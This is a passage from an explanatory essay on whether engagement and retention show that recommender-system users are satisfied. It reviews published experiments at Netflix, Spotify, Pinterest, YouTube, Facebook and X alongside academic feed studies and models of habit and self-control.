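This explanation makes the two findings compatible, but it doesn't show that interest match caused the improvement Meta reports. The gain might have come from the extra model layer or from the changes to how Facebook finds candidates. The studies may also have measured retention differently. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms at the workshop said at least one of their survey models tracked long-term retention, but others didn't. The platforms said the result depended on both the survey wording and the definition of retention.

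Choosing survey questions by how well their answers predict return visits can undervalue useful questions, whether or not return visits are the right test of a recommender. Someone may say that tonight's videos weren't worth their time and still open the app tomorrow. In Bakhshi and colleagues' comparison, that counts against the "worth your time" question, because the answer failed to predict the return. But a survey adds the most in such cases, because that person would look like a satisfied regular user from clicks and minutes alone.

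## Is coming back to a service evidence of satisfaction?

Companies often use retention to decide between options when other signals conflict. If a new ranking formula raises clicks but lowers survey ratings, they can test whether it brings more people back, a result that product teams and executives can both accept. Retention also matters commercially. In January 2026, Netflix told shareholders that it wanted to satisfy members so that they would stay longer, recommend the service to others and value it more.

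Even if satisfied people tend to stay, a rise in retention doesn't show that more people are satisfied, as companies infer when they judge a recommender by retention. Todd Yellin of Netflix gave a counterexample in an interview with Rob Markey, the host of the Customer Confidential Podcast. A product manager at a subscription service can announce, "See, I moved retention!" after raising it by making the cancel button hard to find.

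### Why recommenders don't maximise retention directly

Even a company that fully trusts retention as a measure of satisfaction will struggle to train a recommender on it. A monthly subscriber makes one decision to renew after perhaps a hundred decisions about what to watch. Most subscribers are not close to cancelling, so they renew whether the month was good or mediocre, and the company can't tell which it was from the renewal.

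Suppose 2% of members cancel each month and a better recommender would reduce that to 1.98%, a relative fall of 1%. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a test would need about 7.8 million members in each group to detect the change reliably. It would need only about 640,000 recommendations in each group to detect a relative rise of 1% in the share of recommendations that people play, from 20% to 20.2%. A large service shows that many recommendations in minutes.

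Crediting retention to a single recommendation is harder still. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare it to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects someone's lifetime health. They worked on podcasts at Spotify, where a listener might find a show through search, see it again on the home page a week later and still be listening after two months. Different teams run search and the home page, and either could have led to the continued listening. The search result may also have been useful only because the home page later reminded the listener about the show.

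Companies therefore look for something that happens sooner and more often than a renewal, and that they can connect to a particular recommendation.

### Netflix's proxy reward

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, treat recommendation as a contextual bandit, a type of problem in which a system makes a choice to suit the situation and learns from the resulting reward. The situation is a member's visit, and the choice is what to show. The member may then skip a title, play it, finish it or rate it. A reward function converts those reactions into a number, and Netflix trains the recommender on past data to maximise its expected value.

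The simplest reward is 1 for a play and 0 for anything else. Pan and colleagues call this a strong baseline, but warn that pursuing it too far can promote clickbait. A fuller reward combines plays, completions and thumbs. Netflix hasn't published its weights, so this example awards 1 point for a play, 2 more for finishing and 3 more for a thumbs-up:

| | Thriller with a striking picture | Slow family drama |
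|---|---|---|
| Chance of a play | 30% | 15% |
| Chance that a player finishes it | 20% | 70% |
| Chance that a player gives a thumbs-up | 5% | 30% |
| Expected reward, counting plays only | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Expected reward, counting all three | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The thriller gets twice as many plays, but the drama comes out slightly ahead once the reward includes what happens afterwards.

A member may take weeks to finish a series, and many never give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If Netflix waited for all the feedback, its recommender would be out of date and especially poor at recommending new titles. Netflix therefore trains a second model to predict the missing feedback. Suppose a member has watched the first fifteen minutes of a series, and the model predicts a 40% chance that they will finish it and a 20% chance of a thumbs-up. The reward is 1 + (0.4 × 2) + (0.2 × 3), or 2.4 points. A week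 later, the member has watched five of the eight episodes, the predictions have risen to 75% and 35%, and the reward is 3.55 points.

The predictions come from feedback already observed, so they contain no new information about that member. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it is simpler to define a reward in terms of a thumbs-up, and use a complicated model to estimate its probability, than to write a complicated formula for early viewing. Predictions can also help correct for differences in who gives feedback, much as predicted survey answers can.

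Netflix then tests the new recommender on members. Pan and colleagues report that models that predict better on past data often make no difference in an A/B test, or even worsen the company's measures of long-term satisfaction. This can happen when a model predicts the wrong thing. A model that gets better at predicting plays, for instance, will find more titles that people start and abandon. Netflix responds by adjusting the reward and testing again.

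This process lets Netflix discover that its proxy is wrong, which YouTube largely couldn't do when it used watch time at every level. But with repeated adjustment, a useless reward function can look helpful by luck. If a team tries twenty of them and each has a 5% chance of doing so, about one will. Repeating the successful tests would catch most of these errors, but it can't detect a fault in retention itself, which Pan and colleagues say remains Netflix's "north star".

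### Netflix's undisclosed quality metric

Netflix has also changed how it talks to investors about viewing. When it stopped publishing regular subscriber counts in 2025, it put more emphasis on engagement as a sign of the value members were getting, according to StreamTV Insider. By January 2026, its executives were stressing that not all engagement is equal. In April, Netflix (2026) reported that its "primary internal quality metric" had reached an all-time high and that members return more often after falling in love with a title.

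Netflix (2026) set out the argument at more length in a second letter, in July. It wrote that it had used engagement as "a shorthand" for value, but that quality and variety mattered as well as viewing time. Its best example was live events, which would account for just over 5% of its content spending in 2026 and about 1% of viewing hours, yet six of the ten biggest days for new sign-ups in the previous five years had coincided with them.

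That supports the claim that hours differ in value to Netflix. A boxing match that attracts a million subscribers is valuable to the company even if it disappoints half of them, so sign-ups are poor evidence of how much viewers enjoyed it. Netflix defines quality as how much members "enjoy and love a title", but doesn't explain how it measures this. It could use surveys, thumbs ratings, completions or some mixture of them, and readers can't interpret a record on this metric without knowing which.

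In the same letter, Netflix said it would publish its detailed viewing report once a year instead of twice. Members watched more than 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, up 2%. That is about an hour and 40 minutes a day for each of the 325 million memberships Netflix reported in January. If memberships grew by more than 2%, the average membership watched less than before, but outsiders can't easily check this without regular subscriber counts.

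Morningstar's *Netflix Earnings* called the reduced reporting the biggest reason for a high-single-digit percentage fall in the share price after hours, though it described the fall as an overreaction. Tubefilter pointed out that YouTube was now ahead of Netflix in hours watched worldwide, and that Netflix had still mentioned its own record total.

The argument predates the slowdown, although the timing is convenient for Netflix. Its engineers were already explaining in 2015 why an hour of a series shouldn't count the same as an hour of a film. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Netflix CEO Greg Peters About Engagement and Warner Bros*, Peters, the co-chief executive, said that understanding the value of different kinds of viewing well enough to manage the business by it was "a whole different proposition", and that progress had been incremental.

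In October 2026, Netflix reported that churn, the rate at which members cancel, had fallen from a year earlier even though prices had risen, according to EconoTimes' *Netflix Says Member Churn Improved Year Over Year in Third Quarter* (2026). Staying after a price rise is better evidence that members value the service than staying at the old price. But churn depends on the whole business, including its programmes, and on competitors' programmes, so the fall can't show whether the recommender or the quality metric contributed.

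### Podcasts that listeners return to

Spotify published a more direct test. Its old system recommended the podcast that a listener was most likely to try. Maystre and colleagues added an estimate of how often the listener would come back to the show over the next 59 days:

score = chance of trying the show × (1 + expected days of return)

If a celebrity interview show has a 20% chance of a first listen and those who try it return on one further day on average, it scores 0.20 × 2 = 0.40, counting the first day. A gardening show with an 8% chance of a first listen and an average of nine further days scores 0.08 × 10 = 0.80. The old system would recommend the interview show, while the new one would recommend the gardening show.

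In the first experiment, which ran for a week in twelve markets, each person got one recommendation in a banner on the home screen. Spotify then followed their listening for 60 days. For 37% of people, all the versions in the test picked the same show. Among the rest, the new method produced fewer first listens than the old one, but 81% more minutes with the recommended show and 32% more days of listening to it. The median number of minutes also rose by more than 80%, so a few heavy listeners didn't account for the result.

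Those gains concern one show, and the listener might simply have dropped another to make room. A nine-week experiment on a row of recommended podcasts addressed this by measuring all podcast listening:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| All podcast minutes in the eighth week | +1.7% |
| Minutes with newly discovered shows, first six weeks | +6.2% |
| People who made at least one lasting discovery | +5.4% |

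A discovery counted as lasting if the person listened on at least three days and for at least two hours in total. The new shows didn't just replace other podcasts, although they could have replaced music. The benefit took weeks to build up, so a short test would have underestimated it.

Waiting 60 days to learn whether people stick with a show is a serious problem when the show is new. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that avoids this wait by updating its estimate every day, using whatever part of the 60-day record exists so far. If many listeners have come back on six of the first ten days, the model can already identify the show as unusually good at keeping people.

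In simulations with Spotify's data, *Impatient Bandits* found that whether people returned to a show the next day was a poor proxy for their listening over 60 days. A system that relied on next-day returns kept making serious mistakes, while one that used the listening record as it grew did almost as well as a hypothetical system that could see all 60 days at once. A two-month live test compared the new method with Spotify's earlier long-term model. Each time the app displayed a recently released show, the new method led to over 50% more minutes of listening to that show in the following 60 days. Across all shows the gain was over 10%, with slightly fewer first listens.

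Spotify's experiments show that what people will try differs from what they will stick with, and that a recommender can find the second. Neither study asked listeners whether they were satisfied with the shows they stuck with. Someone who chooses a show on ten different days has had ten chances to reconsider, unlike someone who clicks once. But counting days also favours frequent shows, much as watch time favours long videos. A listener can return to a daily news programme on 59 days, but will return to a monthly history podcast on only two or three unless they work through old episodes.

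### Clicks that predict return, or the opposite

Pinterest, where people browse and save images called pins, searched its records for early signs that someone would come back. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers looked for what this 4% did differently on the day between the two fortnights.

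The answer depended on which of two methods was used to adjust the numbers. One compared each person's activity that day with their past activity. The other compared the person's number of actions per pin seen with their usual rate.

| Behaviour | Compared with the person's own history | Per pin seen |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking pins | Predicts return | Predicts not returning |
| Glancing at many different subjects | Predicts return | Predicts not returning |
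| Saving pins | Predicts return | Predicts return |
| Exploring many subjects in depth | Predicts return | Predicts return |

Suppose someone usually sees 50 pins and clicks 5 of them, but one evening sees 300 and clicks 15. By the first method, their number of clicks is three times the usual. By the second, the share of pins they clicked is half the usual. The same evening can therefore count as evidence for or against clicks.

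Wang and colleagues conclude that clicks mainly reflect broad, shallow browsing and so mislead a recommender. The table is better evidence that clicks can mislead than that people who click more are less likely to return. If people who browse more are more likely to come back, and clicking makes no difference, clicks per pin will still predict not returning, because browsing more increases the number of pins that clicks are divided by. The raw click count has the opposite fault, since it rises when people have more time to browse. Saves and deeper exploration are more convincing because they predict return both as raw counts and per pin.

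Even these signs may not cause people to return. Someone planning a wedding will save many pins and come back next week because the wedding is still ahead. Pinterest therefore added the signs to its ranking and ran live tests. Rewarding pins that led to downloads and screenshots later in the visit raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. The effect is small, but because the tests used random assignment, it can't be explained by users' existing reasons to return, such as a coming wedding.

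### When short and long tests disagree

Another test at Pinterest showed that retention can change direction after launch. Wang and colleagues had noticed that people who opened a pin for less than a second and then did nothing further were often about to leave, so they trained the system to avoid pins likely to get this reaction. The overall figures for the home feed improved, and Pinterest launched the change. Longer measurement then showed that less active users were visiting less and that activity had moved to the home feed from other parts of the site. For less active users, half a second was a better cutoff than a full second. In a month-long test with separate cutoffs for more and less active users, successful visits increased and less active users did not visit less.

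YouTube's decision to demote tabloid-style videos is a better-known example, though published accounts of it differ. In his 2021 post, Goodrow reported that watch time was 0.5% higher over two and a half months than it would have been without the change. In another account, watch time fell at first and rose only later. Both accounts may be correct. If watch time was 1% lower for two weeks and about 0.8% higher for the next nine, the average over the eleven weeks would be 0.5% higher. In that case, if YouTube had judged the change by watch time after only two weeks, it would have kept the tabloid videos.

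Facebook observed a similar reversal over a much longer period when it left some users with fewer of the filters that demote low-quality posts. After a month those users were more active than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. This may be because low-quality posts attract clicks immediately, while disappointment with the feed builds slowly. Another possibility is that Facebook kept adding filters for everyone else, so the two groups' feeds differed more after two years than after one month. Either way, a company that looked only at the first month would have concluded that the filters reduced activity.

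These cases are the best argument for taking retention seriously. Given enough time, retention was higher for feeds with less junk, which people also tend to prefer when asked. But in a launch test of one or two weeks, return visits may be higher for the feed with more junk.

### How use can rise while value falls

Waiting longer to see whether people come back won't show that they are satisfied if they return for reasons unconnected with what they value. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In their model, a platform aims to make its users as well off as possible but can observe only what they do.

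In the model, each user has reflective and impulsive preferences. The reflective ones depend on how the value of the next item compares with other uses of the time. The impulsive ones favour whatever is appealing now, and when they are strong enough, the user continues regardless of that comparison. People may therefore use a service more because its items have become more valuable or because they have become harder to resist.

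A simplified version shows how much the difference can matter. Someone opens a video app in the evening. The first few videos are worth 3 points each and the rest are worth nothing. Every video also costs 1 point, because the person could be doing something else. After the worthwhile videos run out, there is a probability p that impulse leads to one more, then the same probability of another, and so on. The expected number of extra videos is:

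p / (1 − p)

With five worthwhile videos and p at 50%, the person watches one extra video on average. The value of the evening is 5 × (3 − 1) − 1, or 9 points. A company could change this feed in several ways:

| Feed | Worthwhile videos | Chance of one more | Videos watched | Value of the evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 50% | 6 | 9 |
| More worthwhile videos | 13 | 50% | 14 | 25 |
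| More tempting | 5 | 90% | 14 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 5 | 95% | 24 | −9 |

The second and third feeds both get people to watch fourteen videos, so a count of videos doesn't show that one feed nearly triples the value of the evening while the other destroys almost all of it.

Retention is slightly better evidence. Suppose the person's reflective side decides whether to open the app and knows what usually happens next. The person will return to any feed that leaves them better off than staying away, so they will keep using the first three and leave only the fourth, whose value is below zero. Retention can therefore identify a feed that makes this person worse off, but not one that gives them only a ninth of the benefit they used to get.

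Retention is more informative across millions of users, because some get a lot from the app and others get barely enough to keep using it. If the feed gets worse for everyone, those who were close to leaving will go, and average retention will fall. That may be what happened to the Facebook users with fewer filters. But the company learns mainly about people who are close to leaving. Someone who relies on the app to talk to distant relatives may never come close to leaving, even if it wastes far more of their time than before.

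The result is worse if people also open the app on impulse. Someone may pick up their phone in a dull moment and start watching before considering whether they want to. In that version of the model, they can return every evening to the feed that leaves them 9 points worse off. Retention then rises with temptation, as does the number of videos watched.

### Habit and self-control

*Digital Addiction*, by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022), provides the best evidence on how often people behave like this. It describes an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed software that recorded their phone use. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

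The researchers paid a randomly chosen group to use these apps less for three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day compared with the control group. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower, about a third of the original reduction. Using the apps this month evidently makes people use them more next month.

Habit weakens the case for treating retention, or answers to survey questions such as Meta's Retentive Relevance, as evidence of satisfaction. Any change that draws people in today may bring some of them back later through habit, whatever they thought of the videos. Habit alone isn't a sign that anything has gone wrong, since people are also glad of habits such as reading to their children or practising the piano.

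In a second part of the experiment, another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for themselves on each app. They were not paid to use this feature and could ignore it, but their use of the apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day. Someone whose use already matched their wishes would have little reason to restrict it in advance, so the result suggests that many people expect to watch or scroll for longer than they want to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

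That estimate depends on an economic model, and the experiment took place in 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted most people's routines. People would presumably still choose the other 69% of their use if they had perfect self-control, so the estimate doesn't show that the apps are worthless. But a person could cut 22 minutes from their daily use and still open every app every day. The count of daily users wouldn't change, just as retention in the simplified model couldn't distinguish an evening worth 9 points from one worth 1.

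### Paid subscriptions and free apps

Retention means something different on a service that charges. Netflix's cheapest American plan costs $8.99 a month, so a member who thinks about whether to renew, and does, is judging that the next month will be worth at least that much. Opening a free app requires no such judgment, because it takes only time, and people may use it a minute at a time without considering the total.

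Subscribers also get the monthly bill when they aren't in the middle of an episode. In terms of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, their reflective side is then more likely to decide whether they keep the service. Someone who stays up too late watching thrillers can cancel on the first of the month, when the next one isn't about to start.

Returning to a free app requires a person to act, but most subscriptions renew automatically, so a subscriber can stay just by not cancelling, perhaps because they have forgotten they are paying. Visits and renewals together are more informative than either alone. A member who pays but hardly watches is probably staying out of inertia, while one who watches often and accepts a price rise probably finds the service worth the money. The payer and the viewer can also be different people, as when a parent keeps the subscription because cancelling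 it would upset the children.

The companies' incentives differ too. A subscription service without advertising earns the same from a member who watches five hours a month as from one who watches fifty, provided both renew, so it has little reason to keep members watching when they will regret it later. A service funded by advertising would earn considerably more from the third feed in the table than from the original, even though the third feed gives the viewer only a ninth of the value.

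Netflix now has some incentive to increase viewing as well as to keep members subscribed. It expected about $2.7 billion from advertising in 2026, roughly 5% of its revenue. In countries where it offers a plan with advertisements, more than 60% of new members chose that plan in the first quarter. Those members still have to find the service worth its monthly fee, but Netflix also earns more when they watch another episode.

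## What have outside researchers found when engagement and stated preference conflict?

Companies choose which of their experiments to publish, and they often withhold the weights and definitions that outsiders would need to check the results. Researchers partly get round this by paying people to install browser extensions, small programs that can record or rearrange the posts a website displays. They can then compare what people's behaviour suggests they prefer (their revealed preferences) with what people say they prefer (their stated preferences).

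### Posts that people engage with but don't want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter (now X) showed 806 American users with what those users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, a browser extension recorded the first ten tweets picked for each person by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed (a chronological feed). Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they used Twitter. A "yes" scored 1, "indifferent" scored 0 and "no" scored −1.

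Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Participants' stated preferences favoured the algorithm only slightly overall, and favoured the chronological feed for political tweets. Participants rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, but its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The study's preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), reports the political difference as 0.065 points, equivalent to six or seven in every hundred tweets moving from "yes" to "indifferent". Participants still wanted more of the algorithm's political tweets than they rejected.

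The algorithm also picked angrier tweets. Participants rated the anger of the tweets' authors 0.47 standard deviations higher than in the chronological feed, or 0.75 higher for political tweets, and participants' own anger rose by 0.27. Tweets attacking the opposing side made up 11.6% of the algorithm's choices and 8.5% of the chronological ones. The language model GPT-4 gave the tweets' text similar ratings, so the result doesn't depend only on how participants read them.

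The extra anger may explain why people wanted the political tweets less. But the algorithm also picks tweets by strangers, and people may prefer political tweets from accounts they follow.

X's algorithm may favour unwanted posts partly because it learns from replies. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. Participants stated their values, and a language model labelled the values expressed in posts, using a standard list of 19 that includes caring and tradition. The researchers compared the two sets of values with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

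| Compared with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X's algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. People also tended to like and repost things that fitted their values, but their replies had almost no connection with those values. This makes sense if people often reply to disagree. Someone who argues with a post about immigration every evening makes X's algorithm more likely to show them similar posts, and in August 2026 X gave a predicted reply about ten times the weight of a predicted like. If that explanation is right, a platform could reduce the conflict by giving less weight to replies, without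 surveying its users.

The evidence for this account is thin, though. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. The study is also correlational, and a repeat found a slightly positive match between amplified values and those of Republicans (0.04), so the mismatch is well supported only for Democrats. Stated values are also a less direct measure than answers about particular tweets, since a nurse may value caring above everything else and still use X mainly for football.

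### The cost of ranking by people's answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked by stated preference. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they picked the ten with the highest scores and broke ties at random. These are the averages for all three feeds, with emotions on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"):

| Measure | Chronological | Twitter's algorithm | Stated preference |
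|---|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Happiness the reader felt | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Tweets attacking the side opposed to the author's | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| Wish to see such tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The last row mostly reflects the study's method, because the researchers used those same answers to choose the tweets. The rows on anger and happiness are more informative. Compared with Twitter's algorithm, the simulated feed made people happier and less angry. It still made them slightly angrier than the chronological feed did, so people didn't reject every angry tweet.

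Readers mainly rejected anger aimed at their own side. The simulated feed was less hostile than the feed from Twitter's algorithm, almost entirely because it included fewer attacks on the reader's own side. The proportion of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same, and the simulated feed contained fewer tweets from the other side overall.

Suppose a left-leaning reader sees one tweet mocking Democrats and one mocking Republicans, and says they want to see only the second. Ranking by these answers halves the hostility in the feed, but what remains is all aimed at Republicans. The reader is probably happier but sees less criticism of Democrats. Consistent with this, Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the simulated feed and Twitter's algorithm in how tweets made people feel about either side.

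This drawback may be avoidable, because many tweets tie on a three-point scale. Someone who answers "yes" to thirteen tweets, "indifferent" to four and "no" to three has an average score of 0.5, close to the actual average in the study. Thirteen tweets then tie for ten places. If three of them attack the other side, the feed can leave those out and still contain ten tweets the person wanted. When Milli and colleagues broke ties this way, they greatly reduced the number of hostile tweets without giving people more from their own side. A finer scale would produce fewer ties, so removing hostile tweets would more often mean replacing them with tweets people wanted less.

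Nobody used the simulated feed, and it had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. It would also have to predict people's answers, and predictions are much less accurate than the real answers used here. Participants were paid crowd workers, and 77% of them were Democrats or leaned that way. The study is good evidence that choosing political tweets by stated preference gives different results from choosing them by engagement, but weak evidence about how people would feel after a month with a feed built on their answers.

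### When a changed feed gets more or less use

Experiments on people's real feeds can measure use directly. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, political content rose by 15.2% and untrustworthy content by 68.8%. The 68.8% is a relative increase, and most users rarely see untrustworthy content.

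Switching to chronological feeds had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes in surveys up to three months later. The researchers had expected the change to reduce polarization, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

Many people probably did like the chronological feed less, but some could have used it less because they felt caught up sooner. Suppose two people who used to spend twenty minutes on Facebook now leave after ten. One stops because they have reached posts they have already seen and feel caught up. The other gives up after scrolling past thirty posts from a gardening group they had forgotten joining. The company records the same fall in use for both, though it could distinguish them by asking a question at the end of the visit.

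The experiment is also a weak test of stated preference as a ranking signal, because a chronological feed doesn't use people's answers either. It replaces most of the ranking with date order. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the US 2020 election* argues that this makes it a poor baseline. People have joined groups and followed pages on the assumption that Facebook will hide most of the posts, and without ranking nothing limits accounts that post constantly. Chronological order might do better on a service where people had chosen whom to follow with that order in mind.

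In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for seven weeks. Before the experiment, 24% had been using the chronological feed, which they had to select because X showed the algorithmic one by default.

Some of these people were switched to the algorithmic feed they had passed over. They scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on an index of self-reported engagement than people who stayed on the chronological feed. About 82% said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

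So people used X more with the feed they had chosen not to use. They may have been wrong about which feed they would enjoy, or they may have picked the chronological one to spend less time on X. The experiment can't settle this, because participants were paid to stay on their assigned feed and reported how satisfied they were with their lives, not with X. It found no significant change in well-being, but even a much better feed might not noticeably change how someone feels about their life. It would be more revealing to see which feed people went back to once the payments stopped.

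Gauthier and colleagues also found a problem with treating follows as an independent record of what people want. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the algorithmic feed then followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. People chose to follow these accounts, but the algorithm had influenced which accounts they came across. If they switch back to the chronological feed, those accounts will still be in it. The chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues used for comparison probably also included accounts people had found through Twitter's past recommendations, so their results may understate the algorithm's influence.

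### Rankings designed for society

The longest of these experiments measured both time and reported experience. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. An extension sent the first few dozen posts in each feed to a server, which reordered, replaced or added to them. Participants were randomly assigned to the ordinary feed or to one of five alternatives, which aimed to reduce hostility between parties or add reliable news. Together, the alternatives had these effects:

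| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of reported experience | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being | No significant effect |
| Gap in warmth between own party and the other | −1.5 points out of 100 |

Changing the ranking reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit, as expected if their algorithms already maximised it, but increased it on X by about 19 seconds a day. This is probably because X ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions, and the weights that produce the most replies and reposts may not be the ones that keep people on the site longest. An earlier experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, cited by Milli and colleagues, similarly found that moving hostile political posts down on X did not reduce liking and sharing.

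The experience index was based on whether people said that, on each platform in the previous two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. A fall of 0.038 standard deviations is very small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person with an altered feed would report a worse experience than a random person with an ordinary feed about 51% of the time.

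Two of the five rankings accounted for most of the fall. One added news from reliable sources, and the other replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. Both seem to have increased the time people spent on X and reduced it on Facebook and Reddit. Because the index combines all three platforms, it doesn't show whether people spent longer on X while enjoying it less.

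A lower score doesn't necessarily mean the feed was less worthwhile. Someone who reads an accurate report about a flood may say they saw something that affected them negatively and still be glad to know about it. An item survey that asked whether the report was worth reading would distinguish upsetting posts from worthless ones. Stray and colleagues put a weekly question into people's feeds, and one version asked whether reading the platform that day made them angry, sad or disgusted. The rankings had no significant effect on the answers, possibly because few people responded.

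None of the five rankings used participants' own opinions of posts. Diverse Approval came closest. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. It was the only ranking that reduced time on X. But the researchers hadn't systematically checked the model's ratings, and a participant's opinion of a post may differ from that of the average member of either party.

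The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people to get their sample, so the participants were unusually willing to let researchers alter their feeds. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and participants may have made up some of the lost time on their phones, where their feeds hadn't changed. These experiments, like Facebook's own holdout tests, couldn't measure how creators would respond if a platform changed everybody's feed.

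### The case for trusting what people do

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, with good reason. Someone can tell a survey that they want more investigative journalism without giving anything up, but reading a long investigation takes time they could have spent watching football. Their choice shows how they weigh one against the other, and a ranking system has to make the same choice when it decides what to show them.

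People may also give answers that make them look good, to the researcher or to themselves, and so may not admit to wanting to see insults. In the study by Milli and colleagues, the question about wanting a tweet came last, after questions about its author's anger and, for political tweets, about hostility to the other side. By then participants might have guessed what the researchers were interested in, or been thinking about anger more than they would while scrolling. Since the algorithm had picked angrier tweets, this could have lowered those tweets' scores even if people enjoyed reading them. Answering questions about twenty tweets also takes about half an hour, and tired people answer carelessly.

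Stated preferences are also often predictions of what people will do, and people don't always behave as they predict. Meta's users said they wanted more posts from friends, but the time they spent hardly changed when Facebook showed them 20% more of those posts. Someone may always say they don't want celebrity gossip but still read it whenever it appears. If a platform stopped showing it, they might get bored and find it elsewhere.

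Asking people about one post at a time can also misrepresent what they want from a whole feed. A person might want a little political argument among the jokes and family news, and reasonably say "yes" when asked whether they want to see each argument. A feed that ranks by those answers could end up showing only arguments. Behaviour has an advantage here because people stop reading when they have had enough.

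These are strong objections to treating answers as the truth about what people want, but the results fit some better than others. If participants had mainly wanted to look good to the researchers, they should have turned down insults against both sides. But they still asked for attacks on their opponents, which is not especially flattering to admit. Some partisans may consider such attacks respectable, so they may still have been trying to look good, but the result suggests that many people answered frankly.

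Failing to act on a forecast is also ambiguous. A person who plans to stop watching at eleven and is still watching at one may have changed their mind, or may have wanted to stop and failed. In *Digital Addiction*, people who could set their own time limits cut their use by 22 minutes a day without being paid to. Cutting back is also behaviour, and it is more consistent than time spent with people's reports that they use these apps too much.

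Researchers could test the two readings by giving people each feed for a month, unlabelled, and then letting them pay a small amount to keep the one they preferred. People who had asked for fewer angry posts only to look good should pay for the angrier feed. If people paid to keep the calmer feed despite spending less time on it, the extra time they spent on the angrier one would be poor evidence of what they wanted.
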